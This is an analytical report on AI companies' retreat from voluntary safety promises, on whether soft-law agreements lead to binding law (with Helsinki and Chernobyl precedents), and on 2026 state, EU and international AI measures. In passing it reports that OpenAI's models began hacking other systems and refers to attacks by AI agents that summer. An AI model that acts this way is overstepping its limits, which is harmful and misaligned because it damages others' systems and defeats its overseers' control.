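Retreating from safety promises has not obviously hurt AI companies financially. Basu reported that seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, a leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. News of that plan came on the same day as a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. Google had also lost little by dropping its promise not to build AI for weapons.

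High valuations don't prove that companies can break promises without harming themselves. Investors were mainly buying a share of fast-growing revenue, and nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth if it had kept its promise. Some investors may have preferred a company that was free to keep racing. Breaking the promise could also have harmed Anthropic in ways that no market measures. In September Amodei asked competitors to slow down together, less than seven months after his company had concluded that it couldn't promise to slow down alone. Williams and Freund reported that some observers had already lost confidence in Anthropic's commitments in February, and that loss may matter more to a company that needs its rivals' trust than to one that only needs customers.

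Anthropic rewrote its policy and defended the change in public, which is indirect evidence that openly breaking the promise would have harmed the company. If nobody had cared about the old promise, Anthropic could have left the text alone and ignored it. Williams and Freund thought that releasing a model without the required safeguards while the promise stood would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. On this reading, the likely consequences led Anthropic to withdraw the promise rather than break it, but were not serious enough to make Anthropic keep it.

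### The four views and the companies' record

The events of these three years support the sceptics, because the most demanding promise was withdrawn before any company had to keep it. The companies' restraint in 2026 also owed little to earlier promises. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the months around the withdrawal, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training later in the year, when Anthropic no longer had a general commitment to pause.

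The sceptics' argument is weakest on ASL-3. Anthropic put a lot of effort into protections that its competitors hadn't forced it to build, and it says the policy helped bring them about. It might have built them anyway, because it wanted to sell a model that could help people make biological weapons without them. But a company whose staff have a written standard and a deadline probably does more than one that only has good intentions. This effect occurs inside a single company, so none of the models of rival players can account for it.

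The coordination view explains why a dozen companies produced similar documents, but it doesn't yet explain any common limit, because none of the agreements set one. Under the Seoul agreement, each company chose its own thresholds, and the accord leaves the standards for later. If the minimum standards due in January are the same for all six companies, and specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, they would be the first focal point the companies have given themselves.

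The early signatories' higher scores are mildly encouraging for the idea that promises work as signals, since the first companies to promise also had the most to show. But they were mostly the largest developers, with the staff to write reports and enough public attention to make reports worthwhile. The scores give little indication of how any of them would behave when a competitor was about to overtake it. Anthropic's revision is more informative about that. In it, Anthropic told the other companies that it would restrain itself for their sake only if it could see them doing the same. A company with those preferences is worth negotiating with if somebody can supply evidence of the others' restraint.

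## Do weak agreements lead to binding law or take its place?

AI companies could rewrite or withdraw their promises because they alone controlled the wording. They lose that control if a legislature turns the promises into law. A weak agreement may therefore matter mainly for the laws it leads to, but governments may also use it as an excuse not to legislate.

### Why governments start with something weak

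The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the case for weak agreements in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They compared agreements by how strongly each one obliges its parties, how precise its rules are, and how much power it gives a third party, such as a court, to apply them. *Hard law* is strong on all three, and *soft law* is weaker on at least one, so even a ratified treaty can be soft law.

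Abbott and Snidal argued that governments often have good reasons to choose soft law. A hard agreement takes longer to negotiate and takes away more of a government's freedom to act, which states guard most closely in matters of security. If nobody knows how a problem will develop, firm rules may also turn out badly for some of the signatories. With a soft agreement, the parties can try the rules, learn what to expect from each other and tighten the terms later. But Abbott and Snidal thought soft law was often the best arrangement available, and not always a step towards hard law.

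Nuclear safety shows how quickly voluntary guidelines can lead to binding law. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a country should tell its neighbours after an accident that spreads radiation across borders. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout two days later. That September governments adopted a binding convention on early notification. The accident made them want a treaty, but they could finish one within five months partly because they drew heavily on the guidelines.

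### How declarations can get in the way of law

The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, distinguishes *iterative* soft law, which moves towards binding rules, from *substitutive* soft law, which governments use in place of enforcement. He suggests that negotiators look for four features in a draft: a sunset clause or review, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for specific parties, and some monitoring or reporting. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though even one with all four may not lead to binding rules. Floridi classes the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi as substitutive.

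Floridi also thinks that declarations lose force through repetition, which he calls *normative inflation*. Each declaration influences conduct less if governments keep issuing them without becoming more able to enforce them, just as each banknote buys less if a central bank prints money and the economy doesn't grow. He thinks the warnings about AI describe real dangers, unlike the boy's false alarms in Aesop's fable, but that people stop responding because they have learned that nobody acts on the warnings.

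Companies can sign a weak agreement without giving anything up and change very little. Campaigners use up their time on advisory panels, and ministers can answer calls for regulation by pointing to the latest declaration.

This last argument is more convincing than the one about inflation. Floridi's evidence for lost credibility comes largely from research on other warnings, such as tornado alerts, and from the digital industry's attempts to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019, several of which he advised. The European Union (EU) eventually passed binding law. Self-regulation may have delayed that law by years, or its failure may have persuaded legislators to act, and the order of events fits both accounts.

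Even a pledge that makes law less likely can be worth having if it does enough good in the meantime. Suppose a binding law would be worth 1, a pledge is worth *v* as long as there is no law, and the chance of a law is 40% without the pledge. If the pledge lowers that chance to *r*, the expected value is *r* + (1 − *r*)*v*, which is at least 0.4 when

*r* ≥ (0.4 − *v*)/(1 − *v*).

If the pledge achieves a fifth of what the law would, the chance of a law can fall to 25% before the pledge does more harm than good. If it achieves only a fiftieth, the chance can fall only to about 39%. An almost empty pledge is therefore harmful if it even slightly reduces the pressure on legislators.

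### The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada and 33 European states, including the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act. They stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations (UN) as a treaty. The Soviet government mainly wanted a clause calling Europe's borders inviolable, which it took as acceptance of its gains from the Second World War. In exchange it accepted a principle on human rights and a section on travel, family reunification and the flow of information.

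The signatories of the Final Act had promised to publish it, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to document breaches and report them to the other signatories. In Czechoslovakia, the founders of the Charter 77 movement cited the Final Act in January 1977. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and Western diplomats raised individual cases at the review conferences. Bodansky credits these conferences with much of the Final Act's success.

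The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the human rights clauses of the Helsinki Final Act helped to end communist rule. The communist governments wanted recognition and trade, so they couldn't openly reject the clauses without risking the rest of the bargain. Citizens could then present their complaints as requests that the state keep its word. Western governments took up those complaints, which made repression riskier and helped independent groups to survive. By the late 1980s, on Thomas's account, these groups were ready to organise an opposition, and reformers in Moscow had come to accept some of the same standards.

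There are good reasons to doubt how large the effect was. The Soviet authorities arrested Orlov in 1977, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982, when most of its members were in prison or exile. The Charter 77 founders also cited a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the Final Act doesn't fully explain their movement. The historian Stephen Kotkin argued in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that organised opposition was tiny everywhere except Poland and that the communist establishments collapsed from within. Albania refused to sign in 1975 and joined only in 1991, when communist rule there was already collapsing. Romania signed, but hardly any Helsinki activism followed there. There is strong evidence that the text changed how dissidents and diplomats worked, but its contribution to the collapse of communist rule is much harder to separate from economic decline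 and Gorbachev's refusal to send in troops.

The human rights clauses never became a treaty. The Final Act's military section came closer to the path that Abbott and Snidal described. In 1975 the signatories agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In 1986 they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. The 1986 agreement was still not a treaty, but in 1990 NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed a binding treaty that limited their conventional forces. The regular conferences gave governments chances to tighten the terms, though the Soviet Union accepted inspections only after Gorbachev came to power.

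### From company frameworks to state and European law

AI companies' safety frameworks have already become part of binding law. Williams and Freund describe them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside evaluators. The leading companies were already publishing much of this. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Williams and Freund find the content of Anthropic's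 Risk Reports broadly consistent with these summaries. Legislators added some duties that the companies' frameworks mostly lacked, including reporting serious incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers.

The final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, resembles the Californian law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the most serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. A company that follows the code writes a framework, sorts risks into tiers and sends the regulator a report on each model.

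The promise to stop when a model is too dangerous has mostly not carried over into law. Under SB 53, developers choose their own thresholds, as they did under the Seoul commitments. If a developer's framework includes a promise to pause, the developer has to keep it, but can amend the framework and publish its reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet its legal duties, according to Williams and Freund. The company dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. New York's legislature had voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul left the ban out. Under the European code, companies are not supposed to proceed while a risk is unacceptable, although each company defines what it will accept.

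These omissions support the complaint that incumbents write the rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would also have barred the release of unreasonably risky models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53 with Anthropic's support. Downs and colleagues would call SB 53 shallow, since it mostly requires what the leading companies already did. Still, unlike the voluntary frameworks, it covers large developers that had promised nothing and lets the state fine a company that ignores its own framework. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI.

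### Congress after the White House accord

The White House accord could in principle also become binding law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". No federal law had followed by 4 December 2026, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that campaigners, experts and even industry leaders were still urging Congress to intervene.

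Congress was working on AI safety before the accord existed. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In mid-September, two weeks before the signing, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

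Both proposals also included limits on state law. The FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 already requires risk transparency and incident reports. A binding federal law can therefore replace other binding laws, and companies that dislike state rules have a reason to support a federal law. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the revised bill would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which explains the tougher draft better than the accord does.

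It is equally hard to show that the accord has blocked legislation. The Trump administration was already opposing such laws in February 2026, when it wrote to a Utah senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the senate. But the accord gives Trump an alternative to regulation. In June he had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as an apparent move in the other direction, towards what Trump calls "self-policing".

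From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so any law will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's later survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for compulsory safety rules but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump's AI task force is due to report around the start of February.

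### Agreements between governments since 2023

If these agreements were moving towards binding law, later ones should add duties, deadlines or institutions. Some have, but not in a steady progression.

| Agreement | New obligation | Date | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None beyond continued cooperation | Another summit in 2024 | None |
| US-China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
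| Declaration at the UN, September 2026 | None, but it calls for mandatory testing | None | Asks UN members to explore a new institution |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a way to communicate about AI incidents | Talks by November | A regular dialogue and the channel |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Companies allow some outside testing, give early warnings and shut down failing systems | None | None, but a public repository is planned |
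| US-China military understanding, November 2026 | Involve humans in major military operations, by the American account | None | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | Still to be negotiated | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Still to be negotiated |

The Bletchley Declaration had the advantage that both the United States and China signed it. Later summit declarations had more signatories but no stronger commitments. Floridi counts 28 governments at Bletchley and 88 countries and organisations supporting the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives the New Delhi figure as 91 and describes the text as voluntary and non-binding.

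The nuclear statement was much narrower. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the Chinese summary of their meeting made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Both sides can easily recognise this limit, as they can with "no gas". But neither can inspect the other's command system, and neither is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision, so they probably gave up little by promising this. It was unclear whether any talks would follow.

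The November 2026 understanding covers more but is less certain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Because the two governments describe the promise differently, they can't both rely on it, and in that respect it is weaker than the narrower promise from 2024.

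The incident channel is a more practical step, because both governments announced it and scheduled talks for November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that they had not said which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. The guidelines written before Chernobyl dealt with those questions. Agreeing on similar guidelines for AI would be a modest task and give negotiators a draft if a serious accident made them want a treaty. The channel does not address pacing, however. The day after the White House announced it, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

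Groups of countries have asked for more in the two declarations, but the leading AI powers have not joined them. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. None of its 22 signatories was from the United States, China, Britain or France. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain thresholds. They did not name the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

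The Paris Call followed seven weeks later and went further, because companies took on duties of their own. BetaKit lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, as signatories, but not Google or Meta. The signatories plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format and call on governments to develop legal frameworks for AI, according to Global News. By Floridi's test, the Paris Call is better than the summit declarations because it gives companies specific duties and provides for some reporting. It still has no timetable for turning these commitments into law. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

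The texts of 2026 are more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which would be surprising if each new declaration mattered less than the last. But the attacks by AI agents that summer are a more likely cause than the earlier declarations. The UN offers better evidence against Floridi. In 2024 its members adopted a non-binding Global Digital Compact that proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. They set up both in August 2025, and the panel published its first preliminary report in July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). So a weak text led to new institutions within a year, although the panel can only advise.

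The United States is the main obstacle to stronger agreements. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A year earlier, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. Governments had not done so with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

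On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027, which would bring the United States and China into the same negotiation. But Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, as Business Quarter reported. This is close to the substitution that critics describe, because a government that could pass a law now is waiting for an agreement with the United States. That country's president told the UN in September that it "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).
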